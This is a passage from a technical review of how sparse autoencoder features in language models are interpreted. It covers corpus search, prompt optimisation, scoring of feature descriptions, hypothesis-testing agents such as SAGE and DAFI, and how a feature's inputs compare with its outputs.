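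A second approach is to measure the pattern's complexity, for example by the size of the smallest network that can detect it. This avoids counting occurrences, but in natural text complexity and rarity tend to go together. Adding a condition to a pattern never makes it more common and usually makes it harder to detect. For example, "the" in materials science text is both rarer and more complex than "the" in any text. Complexity also depends on the network, because a later layer can build on what earlier layers have computed.

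Retraining is the most convincing approach, since it can change how often a pattern occurs and leave the rest alone. The nearest published example is by Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*. They studied induction heads, attention heads that help a model continue a repeated sequence: after "A B … A", they make "B" more likely. To find the training samples that matter most for a head, they estimated the influence of each sample $z$ as

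$$I(z) = -\nabla L(z)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla F,$$

where $L(z)$ is the model's loss on the sample, $F$ measures how well the head does its job, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The gradients cover only the head's own weights. The result estimates how $F$ would change if the sample counted slightly more in training.

They then retrained Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. Removing the most influential samples, at most 10% of the data in the relevant stretch of training, made the heads form later, and duplicating those samples made them form sooner. Removing or duplicating random samples had little effect. But the heads eventually became about equally strong in every case, so these changes to the data affected when the network learned the pattern more than whether it learned it. The toy model predicts this for a common pattern, but the result may not hold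 for rare ones.

The most influential samples were full of repetition, such as XML, LaTeX and meaningless strings like "AczgAczgAczg". This complicates the formula, because training on XML apparently helps the network respond to repetition elsewhere, so the relevant exposure for a pattern includes exposure to related patterns. A full estimate of $l$ would have to account for this and would need a retraining run for every pattern. Chen and colleagues give some examples of the method for SAE features, but their retraining experiments cover only attention heads.

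### What a fluency penalty approximates

Prompt optimisation uses no corpus, so it has no $q$. In EPO, the fluency penalty partly replaces $q$, because optimising with the penalty amounts to maximising $P(t)\, e^{\beta f(t)}$, where $P(t)$ is the prompt's probability under a language model and $f(t)$ is the feature's activation. This resembles the formula for the shares, with $P$ in place of $q$ and $e^{\beta f}$ in place of $a$. EPO needs no separate factor for $l$, because running the network on a prompt shows directly whether the feature responds.

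However, $P(t)$ is the probability of one text, whereas $q$ is the frequency of a pattern, summed over all the texts that contain it. Suppose one pattern covers a million different 12-token texts, each with a probability of $10^{-16}$, and another covers a single stock phrase of the same length with a probability of $10^{-12}$. The first pattern has a total probability of $10^{-10}$, so it is 100 times as common. But the penalty is lower for the stock phrase, which has a cross-entropy of 2.3 per token, against 3.1 for each of the other texts. The fluency penalty therefore favours formulaic text over varied text, even when the varied pattern is more common.

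The model's probability $P$ depends on how easy a pattern is to learn as well as how often it occurs in training, because a model that has not learned a pattern will underestimate how likely the pattern's texts are. Merullo and colleagues provide some indirect evidence of how much probability and frequency can differ. When they used the model's accuracy and the probability it gave to the right answer to predict how often the answer to a factual question occurs in the training data, they were typically off by a factor of about 67. Adding measures of how well the linear map worked reduced this to about 8. These results concern the probability of an answer to a particular prompt, so they are only a rough guide to the probability of whole texts.

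Whether a fluency penalty is desirable depends partly on which patterns one wants to find, which may be one reason researchers disagree about fluency. Thompson and colleagues point out that the prompts that activate a feature most may not occur in the training data. Such patterns have a share of zero in any ordinary corpus, and a heavy fluency penalty would tend to exclude them too.

Fluent text doesn't guarantee coverage of rare patterns either. De Schamphelaere and colleagues measured the fluency of MAEM's texts with a separate model, Gemma-4-31B. The texts were slightly more probable per token under that model than the real passages whose activations they were meant to reproduce, but MAEM's failures were still mostly on rare features.

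## Testing whether a recovered pattern is right

A recovered pattern is a hypothesis about which inputs activate a feature. It can be too broad, fitting inputs that don't activate the feature, or too narrow, missing inputs that do. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate this with a vision neuron that activates on pets. Their six test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. "Animal" is too broad because it also fits the bear, monkey and flamingo, which don't activate the neuron, while "dog" is too narrow because it misses the cat.

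We can measure these errors with recall, the share of activating inputs that fit the description, and precision, the share of inputs fitting the description that activate the feature. "Animal" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, while "dog" has a recall of 0.67 and a precision of 1. Comparing a description with the feature's top examples measures only recall, so "animal" looks perfect on that test. "Dog" looks perfect if we only make new pictures of dogs and check the activation, which measures precision.

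### Patterns that a formula can recognise

For a few patterns, a formula can decide whether a text fits. Bricken and colleagues scored each string $s$ by how much more probable it is in the supposed context than in the training data as a whole:

$$\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{context})}{P(s)}.$$

They estimated $P(s)$ by multiplying the frequencies of the tokens in $s$. For DNA, they gave A, C, G and T a probability of 1/4 each. For base64, they gave each permitted character a probability of 1/64 and any other character $10^{-10}$. They took the highest score over stretches of different lengths ending at the token, because earlier tokens can contribute to an activation.

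For Arabic script, Bayes' rule reduces the ratio to $P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)/P(\text{Arabic})$. The numerator is 1 if every character belongs to a Unicode block for Arabic script, and $10^{-10}$ otherwise. If Arabic makes up 0.13% of the data, the logarithm is about 6.6 in the first case and −16 in the second, so the score is practically a yes-or-no test.

Bricken and colleagues found with this test that 81% of the tokens that activate feature A/1/3450 are Arabic, but only 25% of the tokens that activate it weakly are. Overall, an Arabic token is about 3,300 times as likely to activate the feature as a non-Arabic token.

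A/1/3450 also stays off on some Arabic text. In the random examples, it was inactive on the prefix "al-" (the Arabic "the") five times, and each time another Arabic feature was active instead. When a character takes up two tokens, A/1/3450 typically activates only on the second. Over 40 million tokens, its activation correlated at 0.74 with the Arabic score, counting only positive scores.

Both kinds of error lower the correlation, so you can't tell from the correlation alone which kind occurred. The correlation for a Hebrew feature was 0.55, partly because another feature is active on the first byte of Hebrew characters. The correlation for the base64 feature was low mostly because the score was too broad. Most patterns, such as Bricken and colleagues' example of text about fantasy games, have no such formula.

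### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

When there is no formula, researchers usually ask a language model to apply the description. The oldest test of this kind is simulation, which Bills and others introduced for neurons in 2023. The language model predicts the activation at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Van der Ben and colleagues used the same procedure in their comparison of corpora.

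Paulo and colleagues argue that a description mainly has to separate activating from non-activating text, because SAE features are zero almost everywhere. In detection, the judge reads a whole passage and decides whether it activates the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the judge decides whether those tokens activate the feature.

Detection and fuzzing can give different results for the same description. Suppose a feature activates on "the" in materials science papers, and someone describes it as "the word 'the'". This description should do well at fuzzing, because the judge can reject passages where other words are marked, but badly at detection, because nearly every English passage contains "the". The description "papers about materials science" might do well at detection but wouldn't tell the judge which token should be marked in fuzzing.

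Detection and fuzzing are also much cheaper than simulation. With Llama 70B as the judge and 100 passages per feature, Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features costs about \$590 for detection, \$680 for fuzzing and \$3,600 for the cheaper form of simulation. They also asked people to rate how well 81 descriptions fitted 700 passages. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores. These correlations only partly support the tests, because the raters judged whether a description fitted a text, and a description that is too broad can still fit every text it should.

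### Rare features and balanced tests

A description can do very well in these tests and still be wrong about most of the text it fits. Suppose a feature is active on one token in 10,000, and its description fits 90% of the activating tokens and 1% of the others. A million tokens then contain 100 activating tokens, of which 90 fit the description, and 999,900 others, of which 9,999 fit it. The precision is

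$$\frac{90}{90 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.9\%.$$

More than 99% of the tokens that fit the description don't activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues' comparisons used 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages per feature. In a test balanced this way, the same error rates would give 94.5% accuracy and about 99% precision.

Testing passages instead of tokens reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the activations are spread out, about one 32-token passage in 313 contains an activation, and the same error rates applied to passages give a precision of 22%.

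To reach 50% precision on tokens, the description could fit only about one in 11,000 non-activating tokens. A sample of 100 non-activating examples can't establish that, because even with a true error rate of 1%, there is a 37% chance of seeing no errors.

The base rate can also reverse a comparison between methods. In De Schamphelaere and colleagues' test, descriptions based on MAEM's texts correctly classified 38% of activating passages and 99% of non-activating ones, compared with 71% and 91% for descriptions based on corpus passages. The corpus descriptions score higher when the two kinds of passage are equally common, by 81% to 68.5%. But if a feature is active in one passage in 1,000, and the non-activating test passages were typical, precision is about 3.7% for the MAEM descriptions and 0.8% for the corpus descriptions. Which description is better depends on whether the goal is to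 find most of the activating text or to have fewer false matches.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested which scores can detect descriptions that are too broad or too narrow. They started with a list of which inputs contain a neuron's concept, then either removed half of the positive labels at random or doubled their number by adding false ones. A good score should fall in both cases. Only five of the 18 scores reliably did: correlation, cosine similarity, the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), the area under the precision–recall curve, and intersection over union (the number of inputs that both fit the description and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do either).

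Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on activating and non-activating inputs, was one of the scores that failed. If a concept occurs in one input in 10,000 and someone doubles its labels by adding random inputs, balanced accuracy falls from 1 to 0.99995, while intersection over union falls from 1 to 0.5. Oikarinen and colleagues got nearly identical results when they used real broader categories instead of random extra labels.

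Correlation passed only when the inputs were sampled uniformly. Simulation tests commonly use half top-activating and half random passages to save money. With this mix, making the labels too broad lowered the correlation for only 60% of neurons, compared with 99.9% under uniform sampling. Bricken and colleagues weighted the examples to undo the oversampling of top-activating passages. Such weighting makes the score very noisy, because each random passage represents a large amount of text and a single error on one can change the score a lot.

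Another remedy is to write difficult negatives. Texts that wrongly fit a description probably resemble the true pattern, and a random sample contains few of them. For a feature that supposedly responds to locks in program code, "He turned the lock on the door" is a more informative negative than a random sentence about football.

Researchers also write new text that fits the description and check whether it activates the feature. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this test favours descriptions that are too narrow. If the pet neuron were described as responding to dogs, every new picture of a dog would activate it, and the test would not reveal that cats do too.

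### When the feature has exceptions

A correct description can fail a test because the feature may respond to only some of the texts that share a pattern. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured this without using descriptions. They collected 15 activating passages per feature, each with ten tokens on either side of the activating token, and asked GPT-4.1 mini to write ten similar texts. A feature's sensitivity is the share of those texts that activate it.

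They sampled 10,000 features from an SAE with 1 million features for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. They excluded features with fewer than 15 activating passages in 2 million tokens, and those that often stopped activating when the passages were shortened. Of the remaining 2,061 features, 1,347 scored at least 0.9 on a standard automated test of interpretability. Of those, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 with 0.2 or less.

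Tian and colleagues conclude that many interpretable features have poor sensitivity, but the 82 they found are only 6% of the high-scoring features. Some of the 82 may have been included by chance, since each feature had ten texts. The true share among all features could be higher, because the exclusions removed rare features and those that need a long context.

To check that the texts were similar, annotators took 62 generated texts that had failed to activate a feature and compared each with that feature's activating passages. Without knowing which texts were generated, they rated 79% of the failed texts and 83% of real activating passages "indistinguishable" from the activating passages, and called only one failed text "unrelated". So the language model had generally written suitable texts. However, a text that people can't distinguish from the examples may still lack something the network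 responds to, or contain something that suppresses the feature, as "Montreal" did for the attention feature.

Feature absorption is one known cause of exceptions. For example, a feature for mathematics may stay off on algebra because a separate algebra feature is active there, and using one feature instead of two lowers the SAE's sparsity penalty. Absorption would help explain why average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with 1 million. The trend remained after Tian and colleagues controlled for how often the features activate.

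A low score can come from a bad description or from a feature that follows no clean pattern. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) present a tool to help people distinguish these cases. It first looks for pairs of similar features that divide one concept arbitrarily, then compares descriptions from three language models and scores from three tests. They also warn that language models both write and grade most descriptions, so a mistake the models share can go unnoticed. Agreement between three models doesn't rule this out, but measuring the feature's activation provides a check that doesn't depend on a model's judgment.

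### Agents that test their own hypotheses

If testing a description takes only a few runs of the network, a language model can use the results to improve it. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, built a system that does this with GPT-5. It reads a feature's ten top passages from Neuronpedia and writes four hypotheses. For each one, it writes a test text, runs the network and looks at the activations. It then does one of four things:

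- accept the hypothesis if the activations match the prediction
- reject it if repeated tests fail
- refine it if the match is partial
- keep it but write a different test if the result contradicts the prediction.

SAGE tests hypotheses until each one is accepted or rejected, or until it runs out of turns. It then combines the accepted hypotheses, so it can assign two separate patterns to one feature.

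Neuronpedia described one feature in Qwen3-4B as "English negative contractions using 'n't'". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", and the feature's activation stayed at zero. SAGE's final description covered only "can't". In SAGE's tests of a feature in Gemma 2 2B, locks in Python, C++ and Java code activated the feature, but locks on doors did not. A summary of the top passages could not have established either boundary, because those passages all activate the feature.

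Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's method on ten features from each of 12 layers in three models. A sentence written from a description counted as a success if it activated the feature more than half as strongly as the maximum in the top passages. Averaged over the 12 layers, the success rate was 30% with Neuronpedia's method and 59% with SAGE. The correlation between predicted and real activations on unseen passages rose only from 0.64 to 0.71. The success rate favours narrow descriptions, and it improved more than the correlation did, so SAGE may have improved precision much more than recall.

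DAFI, an agent from September 2026, explicitly tests texts on both sides of the boundary. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, have a language model write prompts that fit the description and similar prompts that fall just outside it. Activation coverage, $\text{Act}$, is the share of the fitting prompts that activate the feature. Boundary rejection, $\text{Bnd}$, is the share of the outside prompts that don't. The input score is their harmonic mean:

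$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{2\,\text{Act}\,\text{Bnd}}{\text{Act} + \text{Bnd}}.$$

A description with a coverage of 0.9 and a rejection of 0.5 scores 0.64, below their ordinary average of 0.70. A description that fails completely on either measure scores zero. DAFI revises a description for up to ten rounds and counts it as passing when coverage and rejection both reach 0.8. DAFI also describes the feature's effect on the output and how that effect relates to the inputs.

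Despite its name, activation coverage is closer to precision than to recall. Boundary rejection can reveal that a description is too narrow, but only if the missing inputs are close to the described ones. If DAFI described the pet neuron as "dogs", a prompt about cats would probably expose the mistake. But for the neuron that responds to Korean text, HTTP requests, academic citations and English dialogue, the description "Korean text" could get a perfect input score, because nobody would choose an HTTP request as a near miss for Korean.

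DAFI can start from Neuronpedia's passages or collect its own evidence by short-context token probing, which puts every token in the vocabulary into a short template, such as a start token or "The" followed by the candidate token, and records the activation. The start-token version would have supplied the control missing from the revival experiment, although Liu and colleagues used it for ordinary interpretation. The agent can then change the template to look for activations that depend on context.

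For one feature, probing processes about 0.59 million tokens including follow-up scans, against 4.72 million for the corpus pass in Liu and colleagues' comparison. On 100 Gemma 2 2B features, revision raised the input score of descriptions based on probing from 72.7% to 88.5%, and of those based on Neuronpedia's passages from 82.1% to 91.4%. The small final gap suggests that single tokens are a good starting point for many features. The gap may also be small because the score doesn't penalise a description for leaving out distant patterns that only a corpus would reveal.

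SAGE had an input score of 78.3% on the same number of features, compared with 91.4% for DAFI, and used slightly more language-model tokens per feature (0.80 million compared with 0.76 million). Claude Code, a general-purpose agent, reached 94.0% with no budget limit, but it used 13.3 million tokens per feature, and Liu and colleagues ran it on only 25 features.

The comparison with SAGE favours DAFI, because DAFI revises its descriptions to raise this score and SAGE does not. DAFI also keeps its highest-scoring round, so a lucky set of prompts can help. If a mediocre description has a 20% chance of passing with one set of prompts, it has an 89% chance of passing at least once with ten independent sets. Scoring the final descriptions on new prompts would remove this advantage.

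### Using activations to train the explainer

An agent has to repeat its tests for every feature. SAEExplainer, from June 2026, instead uses the test results to train a model that writes descriptions directly from a feature's decoder direction. Like MAEM, it receives the direction as a vector added to the residual stream after the second layer. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, first trained it to imitate Neuronpedia's descriptions. They then had it write several descriptions per feature, and another language model wrote texts from each one. The score of a description $e$ is the highest activation that any of its texts produces:

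$$s(e) = \max_{t \in T(e)} f(t),$$

where $T(e)$ is the set of texts written from $e$. For each feature, they paired the highest-scoring description with the best of those that scored clearly lower, and trained the model to prefer the first. They did this twice, using the improved model to write the descriptions for the second round.

The examples show that a sentence written from a plausible description may not activate the feature at all. Neuronpedia described one Gemma 2 9B feature as responding to code and elements of web development, but a sentence about an HTML template, written from that description, gave an activation of zero. SAEExplainer's description referred to the programming language Dart and several of its libraries and classes. A sentence written from it reached 135.5, above the highest activation Neuronpedia had recorded, 80.6. For a Llama feature, GPT-5's description was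 third-person verbs ending in "-s", and the test sentence also gave zero. SAEExplainer's description was film titles containing the word "Hates", and its test sentence reached 12.4, compared with a recorded maximum of 3.0.

He et al. tested two layers in each of three models, using Han et al.'s measure of how often new sentences strongly activate the feature. SAEExplainer had the highest success rate in all six layers, at 27–58%, and beat the best Neuronpedia descriptions by about 3 to 9 percentage points. Even with SAEExplainer's descriptions, many of the new sentences did not strongly activate the feature.

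The training score has the same weakness as MAEM's reward, because a description needs only one strongly activating text to score well. The description of the Dart feature contains the names "dart:core" and "package:flutter/foundation.dart", which the test sentence repeats, so the description works partly as an activating example. Another description changed during training from naval ships and their specifications to the building and commissioning of Royal Navy ships, including cancelled ones, and its success rate rose from 0 to 100%. The narrower description may well be right, but the success rate can't show whether the feature also responds to ships of other navies. Checking this would require sampling activating passages from a corpus, across the whole range of activations, and counting how many fit the description.

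## How often a feature's inputs and outputs share a meaning

A description of the words a feature promotes often does not describe the text that activates it. For example, a feature that promotes words about birds may not activate on text about birds. Two studies found that the two meanings matched for 41% and 29% of the features they examined. In most of the other cases, the meanings were different but related, like "tourism" and "Malibu".

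### Features that are easier to describe by their outputs

Paulo and colleagues call a feature an output feature if it causes a property of the model's output that is easy to explain in words. Their example, a feature in Gemma 2 9B, clearly promotes words about reputation, but the description of its inputs had a detection score of only 0.6, when guessing would give about 0.5.

They think this may happen especially in capable models. A model may combine many clues to predict that a word about reputation is coming. Describing the feature's inputs then requires reconstructing that computation, at least roughly, while describing its output only requires noticing what the promoted words have in common.

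To score a description $z$ of a feature's output, they had a second language model estimate how probable the description was after it had read text written with and without steering:

$$S = \text{mean}\big[\ln p(z \mid \text{steered text})\big] - \text{mean}\big[\ln p(z \mid \text{ordinary text})\big].$$

In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, features with worse input descriptions had slightly better output descriptions on average. The correlation was weak, so a poor input description is little help in predicting whether a feature's effect is clear. But many features with poor input descriptions had a clear effect.

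### Testing each kind of description on both sides

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested every description with their input test, which uses matching and unrelated sentences, and with an output test. For the output test, the model wrote 12 short texts while they steered the feature, and two more sets of 12 while they steered other features chosen at random. A judge model then had to pick which of the three sets fitted the description, so guessing would succeed 33% of the time.

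Descriptions based on activating text generally did better on the input test, while those based on vocabulary projection or token change generally did better on the output test. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report gaps of up to 15–30 percentage points. The table shows the descriptions' pass rates for two of their sets of SAE features.

| Description based on | Llama-3.1-8B MLP, input | Llama-3.1-8B MLP, output | GPT-2 residual stream, input | GPT-2 residual stream, output |
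|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating text | 56.4 | 49.6 | 44.4 | 44.1 |
| Vocabulary projection | 20.2 | 48.2 | 23.7 | 42.8 |
| Token change | 25.4 | 53.1 | 25.4 | 43.4 |
| Evidence from all three | 62.7 | 51.6 | 60.4 | 47.2 |
| The three descriptions joined together | 39.1 | 55.5 | 42.4 | 46.9 |

In these two sets, the methods differ widely only on the input test. On the output test, the three basic methods score within 5 points of each other, and for GPT-2 the description based on activating text scores slightly higher than the others. The output gap was clearer for residual-stream features in Gemma 2 2B, where 49.2% of descriptions based on activating text passed, against 56.5% for vocabulary projection. So input descriptions often described a feature's output almost as well as output descriptions did, but output descriptions were much worse at describing its input. The output test is noisy,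 as Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge, which may partly explain this difference.

The descriptions that worked best combined the activating text with both lists of tokens. They passed the input test for 60.4% of the GPT-2 features, 16 points more than descriptions written from activating text alone. The promoted tokens therefore seem to contain some information about the inputs that isn't obvious from the top passages. Another possible explanation, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest, is that a longer description gives the sentence writer more chances to include a word that activates the feature.

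### When the same tokens appear on both sides

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, compared each feature's inputs and outputs token by token, without using written descriptions. They took the 20 tokens that vocabulary projection ranks highest for the feature, then collected up to 100 passages that strongly activate it and noted the most activating token in each. The input score is the share of these most activating tokens that are also among the 20.

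For the output score, they steered the feature strongly while the model read the neutral prompt "In my experience,". Of the 20 tokens, they took the one that the model now ranked highest. If its rank is $r$, its probability is $p$ and the vocabulary has $|V|$ tokens, they calculated

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p.$$

The output score is $P$ with steering minus $P$ without it. A score near 1 means steering makes the model almost certain to write one of the 20 tokens next.

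In a sample of 100 features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, features in the first half of each network tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern was reversed, and in between, both scores were low. Very few features had high scores on both.

If nostalgebraist's argument is right, late features should have low input scores, so these scores don't by themselves count against the idea that outputs reveal inputs. Feature 8827 in layer 22, for example, promotes "hair" and its variants, with an output score of 0.81 and an input score of 0. If a feature activates just before the word it promotes, its most activating token will rarely be that word. The high input scores in early layers are also less informative than they look. Gemma 2 uses the same token matrix for inputs and outputs, so an early feature that detects a word will tend to have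 that word in its projection, whatever its effect.

A feature with a low output score can still have an intelligible effect. Feature 9508 in layer 8 activates on "primary" and has "primary" at the top of its projection, but its output score is almost zero. When Arad and colleagues steered it strongly, the model wrote "school" over and over, as though the previous word had been "primary". The score doesn't reflect this effect because it covers only the 20 listed tokens.

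The few features with high input and output scores behave similarly. One in layer 18 activates on "contact", and steering it produced "lenses", which is further down its list of 20 tokens. Another, in layer 20, activates on "mission", and steering it produced "statement". Arad and colleagues confirmed the pattern with pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two words occur together than expected by chance. Features with input scores of at least 0.1 tended to produce words that often accompany their top token. The calculation used only 100–200 word pairs per model.

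The output score was useful for choosing features to steer. The AxBench benchmark rates steered text for the intended concept, fluency and obedience to instructions. Dropping features with output scores below 0.1 raised Gemma 2 9B's average on it from 0.29 to 0.55 in layer 20 and from 0.39 to 0.47 in layer 31. The two- to threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues report is relative to the scores in the AxBench paper, which were lower than their own unfiltered scores. Asking for the concept in the prompt instead of steering scored about 1.07. Liu and colleagues found no gain from the same filter in Gemma 2 2B, although they used a different judge and chose the steering strength differently.

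### Sorting features by how the two sides are related

Matching exact tokens is a crude way to compare meanings, since "hair" and "haircut" would count as a mismatch. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore read the descriptions of 100 Gemma 2 2B features, half from MLP layers and half from the residual stream. They compared descriptions based on activating text with those based on vocabulary projection, using only descriptions that had passed their tests.

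The two descriptions were similar for 41% of the features. For another 23%, they covered different aspects that made sense together. For instance, one feature activates on text about competition in business and finance and promotes words about war. Neither description is very informative alone, but together they suggest phrases such as "bidding war" and "trade war". For a further 23%, the promoted tokens expressed a broader concept than the activating text. For the remaining 13%, the two descriptions had no clear relation.

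Liu and colleagues, who built the agent DAFI, did a similar analysis of 215 features from five layers of the same model. These were the features, out of 250, whose input and output descriptions from DAFI both passed its tests. A language model sorted them into three groups, and the researchers reviewed the results. The table compares the two studies, with Gur-Arieh and colleagues' two middle groups combined.

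| Relation between inputs and outputs | 100 features | 215 features |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | 41% | 29.3% |
| Different but related meanings | 46% | 63.7% |
| No established link | 13% | 7.0% |

One feature with related input and output meanings activates on text about tourism and promotes destinations such as Malibu, Kauai and Puglia. Another activates on trucks and promotes "load", "freight" and "sleeper". One of the features without an established link, in the first layer, activates on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry". Its input and output could still be related, since "to progress an application" is a mainly British usage and the word may be a weak clue that British spellings will follow.

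The studies' results differ partly because they measured outputs differently. Liu and colleagues steered each feature in text that activates it, so their measurement includes the effects of later layers. They also warn that in early layers, vocabulary projection often just restates the inputs, which would inflate the 41% figure. That figure is based on only 100 features, so its margin of error is about 10 percentage points.

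The boundaries between the groups are also vague. When two of DAFI's developers independently labelled 40 features, they agreed on the relation for 70%. Under the language model's instructions, a direct continuation counted as the same meaning, so a feature that activates on "apologize" and promotes "for" could count as a match. Such matches would make 29.3% an overestimate of how often a feature's inputs and outputs express the same concept.

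The share of related meanings could also be too high, because a language model can connect almost any two topics if asked. DAFI linked the word "alone" to "horrible", "disgusting" and "cruel" on the grounds that isolation evokes negative feelings. It also had up to ten rounds to improve its explanation of the connection. A useful control would pair each feature's input description with another feature's output description. If the classifier still found a relation in half of these pairs, the 63.7% would be much weaker evidence that a feature's inputs and outputs share a meaning.

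Conversely, a feature's inputs and outputs may seem unrelated because a description is bad. For one feature that Gur-Arieh and colleagues classed as unrelated, the input description was about notable places, organisations and events "in various contexts", which is too vague to match anything. Vocabulary projection led to a description about self-reflection and purpose, while token change led to one about the word "general". Language models wrote all the descriptions being compared, and those of the inputs or the outputs can be wrong.

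### When activations predict the wrong effect

Researchers often choose features for steering by looking for ones whose activation correlates with a behaviour. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) show in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* why this correlation can fail to reveal a feature's effect.

Suppose two numbers in the residual stream, $a$ and $b$, are always equal in ordinary text, and the output depends only on $b$, rising by 1 whenever $b$ does. A regression of the output on $a$ then gives a coefficient of 1, even though changing $a$ alone has no effect on the output.

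Their general result extends this to any score based only on observed activations and outputs. Ordinary prompts vary the activations in only some directions. If steering moves the activations in a direction where they never otherwise vary, the observations are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign. In their test data, on average over 99.9% of a steering vector's length lay outside the directions in which the activations varied. This is expected because they compared at most 11 prompts at a time, and 11 points can vary in only 10 dimensions. More prompts would cover more directions, but the example with $a$ and $b$ shows that correlation could still be misleading.

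They tested this on four models with tasks such as naming a country's capital. For each task, they regressed the log-probability of the right answer on the activation of each feature's decoder direction at the last token, and picked the ten features with the largest coefficients. They then steered these features slightly on new prompts to measure their real effect. The coefficient was typically 130 to 400 times as large as the real effect. It had the wrong sign in 50% of cases in GPT-2 (the same as guessing), 43% in Gemma 2 2B, 21% in Gemma 2 9B and 40% in Llama-3.1-8B.

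Some of these errors are noise, since the sign of a coefficient near zero is practically random. More reliable evidence comes from the 80 cases where both the coefficient and a gradient-based estimate of the effect differed significantly from zero. Their signs disagreed in 22 of those cases (28%). The gradient estimate had the same sign as the measured effect in all 380 cases, so for small changes it is a much better method than correlation, and it requires only one backward pass per prompt.

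Guo and colleagues also switched off single features, and the coefficients predicted the right sign only 17–35% of the time. They counted a prediction of zero as wrong, so the coefficients weren't necessarily worse than guessing. The regression used only the last token, where many of the features were never active, so it predicted no change for them.

A wrong sign can be consistent with the argument that training makes a feature active where its effect helps. For example, a feature might promote the right answer and be most active when the rest of the model gives that answer a low probability. Its activation would then correlate with a lower probability of the right answer, even though the feature raises that probability, just as people who take medicine tend to be sicker than people who don't. Detecting the benefit requires comparing the output with and without the feature on the same prompt.

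### What next-token prediction would lead one to expect

Linking different meanings helps a model predict the next token. For example, it helps to promote "lenses" after "contact", or the names of resorts in an article about tourism. Nostalgebraist's best example, the "the" feature that promotes " magnetic", would also count as a case of different but related meanings. A high share of such features therefore does not count against the claim that inputs follow from outputs.

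This mismatch between inputs and outputs is a strong objection to using a feature's output label as its input label. Describing the tourism feature's inputs as "Malibu, Kauai and other destinations" would get the topic roughly right but the pattern wrong. Based on the two classifications, copying the output label would give the right input meaning for perhaps 30–40% of features that have good descriptions of both their inputs and outputs, and probably for a smaller share of all features.

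The low pass rates on Gur-Arieh and colleagues' input test are harder to interpret. They told the language model to take each description literally and to include its words in the sentences. For output-based descriptions, this amounts to copying the label, so a failure doesn't directly count against the argument. However, a sentence that contains " magnetic" usually has a word before it, and the test used the highest activation anywhere in the sentence. A feature that activates just before the words it promotes should therefore have passed fairly often, but only 20–25% of the output-based descriptions passed for the Llama features. This is some evidence that the promoted tokens alone are a poor guide to a feature's inputs, at least when measured by vocabulary projection or on random prompts.

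If features are detectors, we would also expect their inputs and outputs to have related meanings. A tourism detector would be useful to the model mainly because it helps predict words common in writing about tourism. So we can't use the classifications to decide between the two readings.

A better test would use the formula from the training loss, which shows where a higher activation would improve the prediction. For a feature near the output, a researcher could switch it off throughout a corpus and calculate, at each position, its weight on the actual next token minus its average weight under the model's predictions. If the argument is right, the feature should normally be most active where this difference tends to be large. Positions with a large difference but no activation would be contexts where the feature could have helped but which the network never learned to recognise.

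## What recovered inputs can and cannot show about what a feature represents

A search for a feature's inputs might return a sentence from a materials science paper. One could conclude from this that the sentence activates the feature, that the feature represents materials science, or something in between. The table lists these claims roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Evidence for it | What remains open |
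|---|---|---|
| This text activates the feature | One run of the network | Which part of the text matters |
| The pattern is sufficient | New and edited texts that fit the pattern activate the feature | Whether other patterns also activate it |
| The pattern is necessary | Activating texts from the whole range of activations fit the pattern | Inputs that no search reached |
| The network uses the feature for the pattern | Changing the feature on such texts changes the output as predicted | Whether the network normally works this way |
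| The feature represents the pattern | All of the above, and a theory of representation | Which theory is right |

Precision and recall measure how sufficient and how necessary an input pattern is for activating a feature. For Bricken and colleagues' feature A/1/3450, Arabic script is nearly necessary but not quite sufficient.

Every search method can support the first claim, because running the network once on a text shows whether it activates the feature, wherever the text came from. Agents such as SAGE and DAFI mainly test sufficiency, by writing new texts. Corpus search is the best starting point for testing necessity because it can sample activating texts that nobody wrote to fit a description. Optimisers and trained generators can refute necessity by finding an activating text that doesn't fit the description, but failing to find one is only weak evidence for necessity. Only interventions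 on the feature, such as steering it or switching it off, provide direct evidence about the fourth claim.

### Optimised images can be unrepresentative

An optimised input really does activate the feature, but it may say nothing about the inputs that normally do. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built image networks in which the two are unrelated. They started with a unit $F$ that responds to feathers and a unit $D$ that responds to donuts. They then trained a classifier $E$ to output 1 for natural images and 0 for images made by optimisation, and combined the three into a new unit:

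$$A = \text{ReLU}\big(F - k(1 - E)\big) + \text{ReLU}\big(D - kE\big)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $k$ is a large constant. With $F = 3$, $D = 5$ and $k = 100$, the unit's activation is 3 on a photograph and 5 during optimisation. The unit therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but optimising an image to activate it produces an image of a donut.

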